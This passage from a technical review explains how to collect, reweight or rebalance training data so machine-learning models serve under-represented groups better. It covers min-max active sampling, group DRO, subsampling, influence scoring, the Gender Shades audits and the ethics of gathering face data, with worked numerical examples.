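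*MOSAIC* (2026) applies the same kind of budgeting to language models. It divides a pool of fine-tuning examples into slices and chooses how much of the training budget each slice receives. After each round, it records how badly the model performs on every slice, how often the model fails and which kinds of failure are most common. A software agent uses these records and the results of earlier rounds to propose how to divide the budget in the next round.

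Each round starts from the same base model, so nothing learned from one mixture carries over into the next. This makes it easier to attribute a change in performance to the data. It also lets the developers reduce a slice's share if increasing it made the model worse elsewhere, whereas Slice Tuner can only add to the data the company already has.

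## What happens when collection follows the worst-served group?

Slice Tuner has to forecast how much each group would gain from more data. A simpler rule, which needs no forecast, is to train a model, find the group with the highest loss, collect more data from that group, and repeat. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues analyse a version of this rule in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (2020). Its goal, min-max fairness, is to make the highest group loss as low as possible. A well-served group should lose accuracy only if that helps the worst-served one.

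In their version, developers keep a fixed comparison set with examples from every group. At each step, they measure every group's loss on this set, draw a new example from the group with the highest loss, and adjust the model slightly to reduce its loss on that example. The final model uses the average of the parameters from all T steps. If the loss is convex, as in linear and logistic regression, then

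expected worst-group loss ≤ lowest possible worst-group loss + W × L / √T + 2R

Here W limits how far the parameters can move from their starting values, L is the steepest slope of any group's loss, and R limits how far losses on the comparison set can differ from the true losses. Taking four times as many steps halves the middle term. R depends mainly on the group with the fewest comparison examples. The guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, although the rule also helped the worst-served group when the researchers tried it on a small network.

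The "lowest possible" loss is the best that any single model of the chosen type can achieve, and it may still be high. In one test in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, a model used age, education and personality scores to predict whether people had used cannabis in the past decade. The researchers grouped people by country, and the final model misclassified about 30% of British participants and 16% of Americans. Two other min-max methods reached the same loss for the British group, so the remaining gap probably reflects how hard that group was to predict. A comparison set of only 20 people per country worked about as well as the full dataset.

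In that test, the rule drew repeatedly from the same 1,885 records, which amounts to giving some people more weight. The result is therefore better evidence about reweighting than about collecting new data.

### High losses and steep curves

The rule is based on how high a group's loss is, whereas a learning curve shows how fast that loss would fall with more data. In the earlier example of Europe and Asia, the worst-group rule would buy all 400 records for Asia, which had the higher loss but the flatter curve. Asia's loss would fall from 0.549 to 0.512, and Europe's would stay at 0.497. Slice Tuner with λ = 1 would have left Asia at 0.524 and cut Europe's loss to 0.449. Compared with Slice Tuner, the worst-group rule leaves Asia's loss 0.012 lower and Europe's 0.048 higher.

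In return, the company needs only one round of training per purchase, instead of the dozens needed to fit learning curves. The company also bases each purchase on measured losses, so if one group's data raises another group's loss, the harmed group gets higher priority in the next purchase.

Measured losses can mislead, though, when collectors get new test examples from a group only by collecting from it. If a group looks well served in a small early sample, a collector who always chooses the group with the highest measured loss may ignore it for a long time. In 100 simulated runs in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (Shekhar, Fields and colleagues, 2021), this plain rule often got stuck on the wrong mixture of groups.

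One alternative adds a bonus to each group's measured loss, and the bonus is larger for groups with fewer examples. It also sets aside one of every two examples for measurement, so half of the collected data isn't used for training. In the simulations, both this method and a simpler one that sometimes picks a group at random converged on the right mixture.

Shekhar and colleagues also trained image networks to classify faces from five ethnic groups as male or female. Accuracy was lowest for Asian people, who appeared in 14% of the available images. Rules that directed collection toward the worst-served group gave clearly better worst-group accuracy than collecting equal numbers from each group or keeping the natural proportions.

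### A group that absorbs the budget

The worst-served group can be the largest one. In the older census income data, Shekhar and colleagues found the lowest accuracy among white men, who made up 63% of the records, so the adaptive rules kept sampling mainly from them. Worst-group accuracy levelled off near 80.5%, roughly the best that logistic regression can do for white men even when fitted to them alone. Other groups could still have benefited from more data.

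A small group can use up a budget in the same way. Suppose the app company has 400 records each from Africa and Asia, but its African records lack browsing histories. With n records from a group, the loss is 0.60 + 1/√n for Africa and 0.30 + 3/√n for Asia. The company can buy 1,200 more records.

| | Africa's loss | Asia's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 0.650 | 0.450 |
| All 1,200 from Africa, as the rule recommends | 0.625 | 0.450 |
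| All 1,200 from Asia | 0.650 | 0.375 |

Africa's loss can never fall below 0.60, so the rule would never buy an Asian record, however large the budget.

Faulty labels cause the same problem. If a fifth of a group's yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, even a perfect model appears to be wrong 20% of the time. Systematic errors are worse because the model can learn them. Abernethy and colleagues give the example of arrest records that reflect biased policing. Collecting more of these records may lower the measured loss while making the model better at reproducing the bias.

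Shekhar and colleagues prove a guarantee for their own method, but it excludes such groups. It assumes that the best model for any one group does better on that group than on any other group. Abernethy and colleagues report that this assumption never held in their experiments.

Shekhar and colleagues suggest also tracking whether a group's accuracy is still rising. For every pair of rounds, their statistic adds one if accuracy was higher in the later round and subtracts one if it was lower. Accuracies of 70%, 72%, 71% and 73% give a score of 5 − 1 = 4, while a group that has stopped improving scores near zero. Groups with high scores get higher priority. In a simulation where one group could not improve, this raised the other group's accuracy by four percentage points, with about the same worst-group accuracy. The statistic may be less reliable for a small group whose measured accuracy varies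 a lot by chance.

Abernethy and colleagues propose a simpler safeguard, which is to draw some examples from the whole population instead of from the worst-served group. This prevents one group from taking the entire budget. But if 90% of the app company's customers are American, about nine in ten of those examples will come from Americans.

### Choosing a hospital instead of a patient

Collectors often can't choose a group directly. A researcher who wants more data from Black patients may have to choose a hospital that has many of them, and will also get data from its other patients. In *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024) compare two ways to choose the hospital. Sampling for representativeness picks the hospital that brings the dataset closest to a target mix of groups. Sampling for fairness trains a model, finds the group with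 the lowest AUC, and picks the hospital expected to have the highest proportion of that group.

These goals can conflict because some groups are harder to learn. Borza and colleagues analyse a classifier that learns a separate cut-off for each group. If σ measures the noise in a group's labels, they give the expected difference in error between groups 0 and 1 as

√(2/π) × (σ₀/√n₀ − σ₁/√n₁)

A group with twice the noise needs four times as much data as the other group to bring this difference to zero. With 1,000 examples, the noisier group would get 800 and the other 200, whatever their shares of the population. The formula leaves out noise that more data can't remove, so the model may still be less accurate for one group even with this split.

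Borza and colleagues tested both approaches on intensive-care records, using training sets of 2,000 patients. They also drew patients from all the hospitals combined to separate the effect of group shares from the effect of choosing hospitals.

With direct sampling, raising a group's share of the training data improved the model for that group or made little difference. At least one mixture gave equal AUCs for older and younger patients, but none gave equal AUCs across ethnic groups or genders. Tan and colleagues also found no reliable link in intensive care between a group's share of the data and the model's accuracy for that group.

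When data was collected by choosing hospitals, raising one ethnic or gender group's share above its share of the test data eventually made the model worse for every group, including the one that had gained patients. Borza and colleagues attribute this to collecting by site, since two different ways of choosing hospitals gave similar results. One possible reason is that only a few hospitals have an extreme mix of patients, so reaching that mix means giving up variety in other respects.

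Across the datasets studied, more representative training sets rarely produced fairer models. Sampling for fairness reduced the differences between groups, but the resulting datasets were rarely representative and often overrepresented majority patients or customers. A hospital network that promises both a representative dataset and equal accuracy may therefore have to choose between them.

The worst-served group may also need a different model. In the older census income data, changing the groups' shares had little effect unless one group was almost absent. Using more and deeper decision trees narrowed the gap between men and women in how often the model correctly classified high earners. Overall accuracy tended to rise too, although the most complex models had a somewhat lower AUC.

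### Scoring individual examples

Two records from the same group can have very different effects on a model. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Without Harm*, estimate each candidate record's effect before adding it. They use gradients, which are lists of numbers that describe how a loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. If the model takes one training step on a candidate, then

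change in validation loss ≈ −η × (candidate's gradient · validation gradient)

where η is the size of the step and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Pang and colleagues calculate this once for ordinary loss and once for a smooth measure of the gap between groups. A useful candidate lowers both.

Suppose a model has two parameters, η is 0.1, and a candidate's gradient is (2, −1). If the validation gradient for ordinary loss is (1, 0.5), the dot product is 1.5 and the loss should fall by 0.15. If the gradient for the gap is (0.5, 3), the dot product is −2 and the gap measure should rise by 0.2. The method rejects this candidate because it would widen the gap, even though it would improve accuracy.

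The calculation does not use the candidate's group. Developers need group labels only to measure the gap on the validation set, so they do not have to ask everyone in a large pool for their race or gender. They also need the correct answer for each candidate, which they may not yet have. Pang and colleagues first guess it, then pay for the correct answers of the most promising candidates and check the scores again. A company using this method may therefore pay for some answers and then discard the records.

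On photographs of celebrities, the method produced a smaller gap between men and women than random selection and two standard selection methods, at similar accuracy. The gap barely changed when the validation set shrank to about 400 images. On income data, the method produced the smallest gap between age groups in how often the model recognised high earners, but its gap in how often the model predicted a high income was similar to the alternatives. On criminal-justice records, it had a better trade-off between accuracy and equality between races.

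None of these tests compared the method with collecting data from the worst-served group. The researchers also balanced the groups in the income and criminal-justice data before they started, so those tests provide little evidence about correcting an imbalance.

Choosing records by influence score alone can go wrong because a record's value depends on what the developers have already added. Hasan and Pradhan tested this by running DataSift without the bandit algorithm that chooses between clusters. On the newer census income data, the full system met its fairness threshold with 4% of the pool and raised accuracy by 10%. The version using only influence scores needed 12% and cut accuracy by nearly 23%, because it kept selecting similar records from the disadvantaged group. On the older income data, it eventually made the model biased in the opposite direction.

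The bandit alone did not work well either. Hasan and Pradhan's 2024 poster, *Data Acquisition to Improve Machine Learning Fairness through Multi-Armed Bandit*, describes an early version that chose records at random within each cluster. That version collected only from the dominant cluster and did just slightly better than random collection.

### Face analysis after an audit

The best-known case of companies responding to poor results for one group began with *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. The systems each misclassified less than 1% of lighter-skinned men, while their error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies.

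| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Re-audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit greatly reduced their error rates for the group they had served worst. IBM's rate halved, whereas the company had reported a tenfold drop from its own test. Amazon and Kairos had high error rates, which suggests that the improvement was not simply industry-wide progress, but there are no earlier results for those two to show how much they had changed.

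The re-audit cannot show how much of the improvement came from new data. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data, with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and had also improved the classifier. Both audits used the same photographs, including about 270 of darker-skinned women, and the companies knew what kind of test to expect. The results show that the large errors were avoidable, and more varied data plausibly helped reduce them.

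Heart-disease prediction offers a clearer comparison. As Borza and colleagues recount, the Framingham Heart Study began in 1948 with almost exclusively white participants, and its risk formula gave inaccurate predictions for other populations. When researchers kept the same risk factors but re-estimated their weights on racially diverse groups, the formula performed about equally well across races. Because the risk factors didn't change, the improvement can be attributed more directly to the data.

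### Who supplies the extra data?

Data about small groups is often scarce because few buyers will pay for it. Chaintreau, Maio and Ziani (2025), in *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market*, model sellers who choose how many examples to produce for each group. If all groups have learning curves with the same exponent β, then

examples produced ∝ (value of accuracy for the group / cost per example)^(1/(β+1))

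Suppose buyers value accuracy in a rarely used language a tenth as much as accuracy in a common one, and each example in the rare language costs three times as much to produce. With β = 0.5, sellers produce about a tenth as many examples in the rare language. If the cost is too high relative to the value, they produce none.

A marketplace could accept only datasets with a required mix of groups. In a small market, this rule can drive sellers out altogether, leaving a group that had a little data with none. If sellers would have produced some data for every group anyway, requiring equal shares never does this, but any other fixed mix can. In a large market, the cost of the rule can become negligible relative to total earnings. With β = 0.5, when the value of accuracy rises tenfold, the best amount to spend on data rises only about 4.6 times, which leaves more revenue to pay for balance.

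These results are purely theoretical. They also assume that one group's data neither helps nor harms predictions for another, so they leave out any benefit to the minority from reducing surplus majority data.

In the model, examples can simply be bought, but examples of people require their cooperation. Collecting 10,000 faces involves one in a thousand members of a population of ten million, but one in ten members of a population of 100,000. Collecting equal numbers from both therefore places a hundred times the burden per person on the smaller group. Its members may also be easier to identify in a dataset, even without names.

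Pressure to find underrepresented faces has led companies to collect images without proper consent. NBC News reported in 2019 that IBM had collected nearly a million photographs from Flickr, without asking the people in them, to make face recognition fairer. The same year, the *New York Daily News* reported that a contractor working for Google had sent workers to offer homeless people with darker skin small gift cards in exchange for face scans. Some workers said their supervisors had told them to conceal what they were recording.

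The method from Pang and colleagues reduces how many people must disclose their race or gender, but some still have to, and other details in a record can reveal group membership anyway. The method also leaves open whether people want the system to work better on them. Customers who get poor app recommendations would probably welcome more accurate ones, but people whom the police already watch closely may have good reason not to help a face-recognition system identify them.

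## What can be done with surplus majority data that has already been collected?

Collecting more data from a small group takes money and people's cooperation, so a company that already holds too much majority data may first want to change how it trains its model. The surplus records affect the model only through the weight they get in training, which the company controls.

The app company's original data had 900 American records and 100 from elsewhere, so training on average loss gives the two groups weights of 90% and 10%. Four common methods change these weights.

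| Method | American records | Other records | Weight of each group | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | 100 | 100 | 50% each | Discards 800 records |
| Repeating minority examples (oversampling) | 900 | 100, nine times each | 50% each | Magnifies chance quirks of the 100 records and makes each pass longer |
| Reweighting | 900, each counted 0.56 times | 100, each counted 5 times | 50% each | Magnifies the same quirks |
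| Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) | 900 | 100 | Moves towards the group with the higher loss | May favour a group whose loss cannot fall |

The reweighting row uses a formula from Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*:

weight of each record = total records / (number of groups × records in its group)

This gives 1,000/(2 × 900), or 0.56, for an American record and 1,000/(2 × 100), or 5, for any other.

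The star-rating example shows the benefits and drawbacks of balancing the data. As before, the company predicts one rating for everyone, and ratings within each group have a variance of 1. The table gives the minority's excess risk.

| Method | Groups differ by 0.5 stars | Groups differ by 0.05 stars |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.2035 | 0.0030 |
| Subsampling | 0.0675 | 0.0056 |
| Reweighting or repeating | 0.0653 | 0.0034 |

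When the groups differ a lot, all the corrections cut the minority's risk by about two-thirds. When they barely differ, there is little bias to remove, and the corrections only add noise. Subsampling adds the most noise because it discards 800 ratings that carry information about both groups. Reweighting keeps those ratings, but its estimate is still as noisy as a plain average of 360 ratings because half the weight falls on just 100 people.

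With a half-star difference, the reweighting that produces this improvement also raises Americans' excess risk from 0.0035 to 0.0653. The average risk over all customers nearly triples if 90% of them are American, but falls by more than a third if half are.

Group DRO has no fixed weights. It minimises the loss of whichever group has the higher loss, so its predictions also depend on how noisy each group's ratings are. Suppose the groups' average ratings differ by half a star, and ratings have a variance of 1 among Americans and 1.2 in the minority. With plenty of data, group DRO predicts a rating 0.05 stars from the minority's average and 0.45 from the Americans', which is equivalent to giving the minority 90% of the weight. If the minority's variance were 1.25, group DRO would predict the minority's average and the American ratings would have no effect, even though no prediction can remove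 the extra variance.

Kumar and Rose found a similar pattern in simulated classification. They trained models on 5,000 records and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. When both groups followed the same rule, every correction only added noise. When the rules differed, reweighting and repeating examples improved the AUC for the underrepresented group, but less consistently improved the share of positive cases that the model caught.

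### Simple balancing and group DRO

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared these methods on two collections of photographs and two of text. The text collections were CivilComments, where the model must classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and MultiNLI, where it must decide whether the second sentence in a pair contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Each group again combined a correct answer with an irrelevant feature, such as a mention of religion or a negation word in the text. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

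| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO leads only because of its result on MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, it averages 81.3%, the same as reweighting and slightly below subsampling. Negation words appear in only 7% of the MultiNLI pairs, so a model has to learn other cues, and subsampling discards 96% of the examples it could learn them from. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing is too drastic for such a mild shortcut.

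Subsampling was the fastest method, taking about 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 39 for group DRO. It also depended least on careful tuning. Without early stopping and with a weak penalty on large parameters, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for subsampling.

One reason is that reweighting resembles subsampling early in training. Idrissi and colleagues implemented reweighting by drawing examples from each group equally often. If the app company did this, after 1,000 draws its model would have trained on nearly all 100 minority records, about five times each, but on only about 384 of the 900 American ones. With further training, the model would cover the rest of the American records but also have more chances to memorise the minority records.

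LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, balanced classes such as blond and non-blond without using group labels. On CelebA and CivilComments, repeating or reweighting the smaller class raised worst-group accuracy at first, but it then collapsed, ending no better than with no correction. The researchers think the models overfitted the few minority examples in the smaller class. They trained the models for longer than usual (about three times as long on CelebA), and well-timed early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse.

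On the Waterbirds dataset, subsampling the landbirds to match the number of waterbirds also cut the landbirds photographed on water from 184 to about 56, and accuracy for the worst-performing group suffered. A company that balances its data on one feature can therefore shrink a small group defined by another feature.

As a compromise, LaBonte and colleagues propose discarding some of the larger class and then repeating the smaller one. The app company could keep 300 American records and count each non-American record three times instead of nine. This compromise beat the other methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but subsampling did better on CelebA.

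### Retraining only the last layer

A company may be able to use its surplus data through last-layer retraining, a method used by Chaudhuri and colleagues. Developers train the whole network on the large, unbalanced dataset, then replace only the last layer, training the new one on a smaller set of examples they had held back. The surplus helps the network learn useful features, and the smaller set determines how the network combines them into an answer.

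Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why this had seemed to work even when the held-back examples were also unbalanced. They used the same four datasets as Idrissi and colleagues, holding back a fifth of the training data for Waterbirds and half of the validation data for the others. They varied the balance of each stage separately, from one minority example per twenty majority examples to equal numbers, without changing the amount of data in each stage.

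Retraining on held-back data helped significantly only when that data was more balanced than the original training data. When it was less balanced, retraining lowered the worst group's accuracy. Earlier successes with supposedly unbalanced data came mostly from hidden balancing, such as giving extra weight to examples that the first model got wrong.

How developers balance the held-back set also affects worst-group accuracy, and Hill and colleagues call the effect "dramatic". On CelebA, subsampling that set consistently gave better worst-group accuracy than repeating or reweighting its examples, regardless of the first-stage method, while average accuracy barely changed.

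Equal group sizes are not always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates a target mix from how easily a model can recognise the right answer and the irrelevant feature. In one test on artificial bird photographs, repeating examples until the groups were equal left worst-group accuracy at about 37%, while repeating them to reach the calculated mix raised it to 54%. The paper also reports a large gain from subsampling to equal sizes, but its worst-group accuracy (83.7%) is higher than its average over all groups (77.7%), so at least one figure must be wrong.

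### When reweighting makes a model miss more cases

Some reweighting methods adjust for how common an outcome is in each group, as well as or instead of the groups' sizes. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested a widely used one:

weight = (group's share of records × outcome's share of records) / share of records with both

In one simulation, a minority makes up 20% of the records. The event to predict, such as an illness, has a baseline prevalence of 13.5% in the minority and 10% in the majority, or 10.7% overall. The formula gives minority members with the illness a weight of about 0.79 and those without it a weight of about 1.03. Both groups then have a weighted prevalence of 10.7%, and the minority still has 20% of the total weight.

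The model therefore learns that the minority is at lower risk than it is. For logistic regression with group membership as an input, the method changes a group's predicted log-odds by

ln(P / (1 − P)) − ln(P_g / (1 − P_g))

where P is the overall prevalence and P_g the group's own. Here the change is −0.26 for the minority, which lowers a predicted risk of 55% to about 48%. If the model flags everyone above 50%, it no longer flags that person. The overall prevalence lies closer to the larger group's, so a small group usually gets the bigger shift. When the group with the higher prevalence was the majority, the change was only −0.07.

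Across 3,000 simulated datasets, reweighting raised the minority's false-negative rate (the share of real cases that the model missed) from 30.7% to 36.8%. That is about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. Among six types of model, the increase ranged from 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points when the group with higher prevalence was the minority, and from 1.4 to 2.3 points when it was the majority.

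Two common checks would have missed the damage. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points because people near the cut-off are about as likely to be healthy as ill, so the model avoids nearly one false alarm for each extra case it misses. With logistic regression, the gap in false-negative rates shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, but about three-quarters of that reduction came from a rise in the minority's rate.

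In simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, reweighting helped when the minority had the lower prevalence. With logistic regression, the minority's false-negative rate fell by 11.2 points. Reweighting may also help when records understate a group's illness, for example because doctors screen its members less often, but the simulations used only accurate records and so did not test this. Their figures also do not apply to the weights of 0.56 and 5 in the app example, which change how much each group counts but not the prevalence within each group.

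### Too few examples to reweight

Kumar and Rose tried corrections for group size on real hospital records, using models that predict which patients with heart failure will die in hospital. They trained the models on records from Boston or from Stanford and tested them on later records from Stanford. No correction consistently raised the AUC within groups, and some lowered it. Results for other measures depended heavily on the type of model and the cut-off. For some groups, one type of model improved by up to 15 points in the share of deaths it predicted or the share of its death predictions that were correct.

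A smaller group may have very little data. The Boston data contains 29,614 hospital stays by White patients and 45 by Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients. To give these groups equal weight, developers would have to count each of the 45 stays about 658 times. Only about six of the 45 stays ended in death, so anything unusual about those six patients would strongly influence what the model learned about the group.

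Kumar and Rose also generated artificial records, either by blending similar minority records or by training a neural network to imitate them. Both methods start from the same few patients, so they cannot show what a patient unlike any of them would look like. Kumar and Rose warn against treating artificial data as a substitute for collecting more diverse records.

### Can correcting the data match buying the right data?

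Reweighting the data can work almost as well as collecting balanced data when the pull towards the majority causes nearly all the harm. In the star-rating example with a half-star difference, reweighting the 900 American and 100 other ratings gives the minority an excess risk of 0.0653, compared with 0.0635 if 500 ratings had been collected from each group.

The shortage of minority data matters more when a group needs its own prediction. If the company predicts a separate rating for the minority and uses the American ratings in the best possible proportion, the minority's excess risk is 0.0096 with 100 minority ratings and 0.0020 with 500. No choice of weights closes that gap, because the company lacks the information in the other 400 ratings.

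Rolf and colleagues prove a related result for estimating a weighted average of the groups' losses. Some other mix of data, with different weights, gives the same estimate on average with less noise, unless the weights already suit how much losses vary within each group. This fits their finding that corrections helped less than a well-chosen mix.

Correction also requires setting aside some minority data, because developers need held-out examples from each group to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 17 points for the three corrections in their table above. A company with 100 minority records might have to hold out 30, leaving 70 for training.

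Still, retraining usually costs less than collecting more data, so it makes sense to try a correction first. If the minority's loss falls far enough, the company can keep its surplus without buying more data. If the loss barely falls, the company probably needs more minority records or more informative features, and additional American records are unlikely to provide either.
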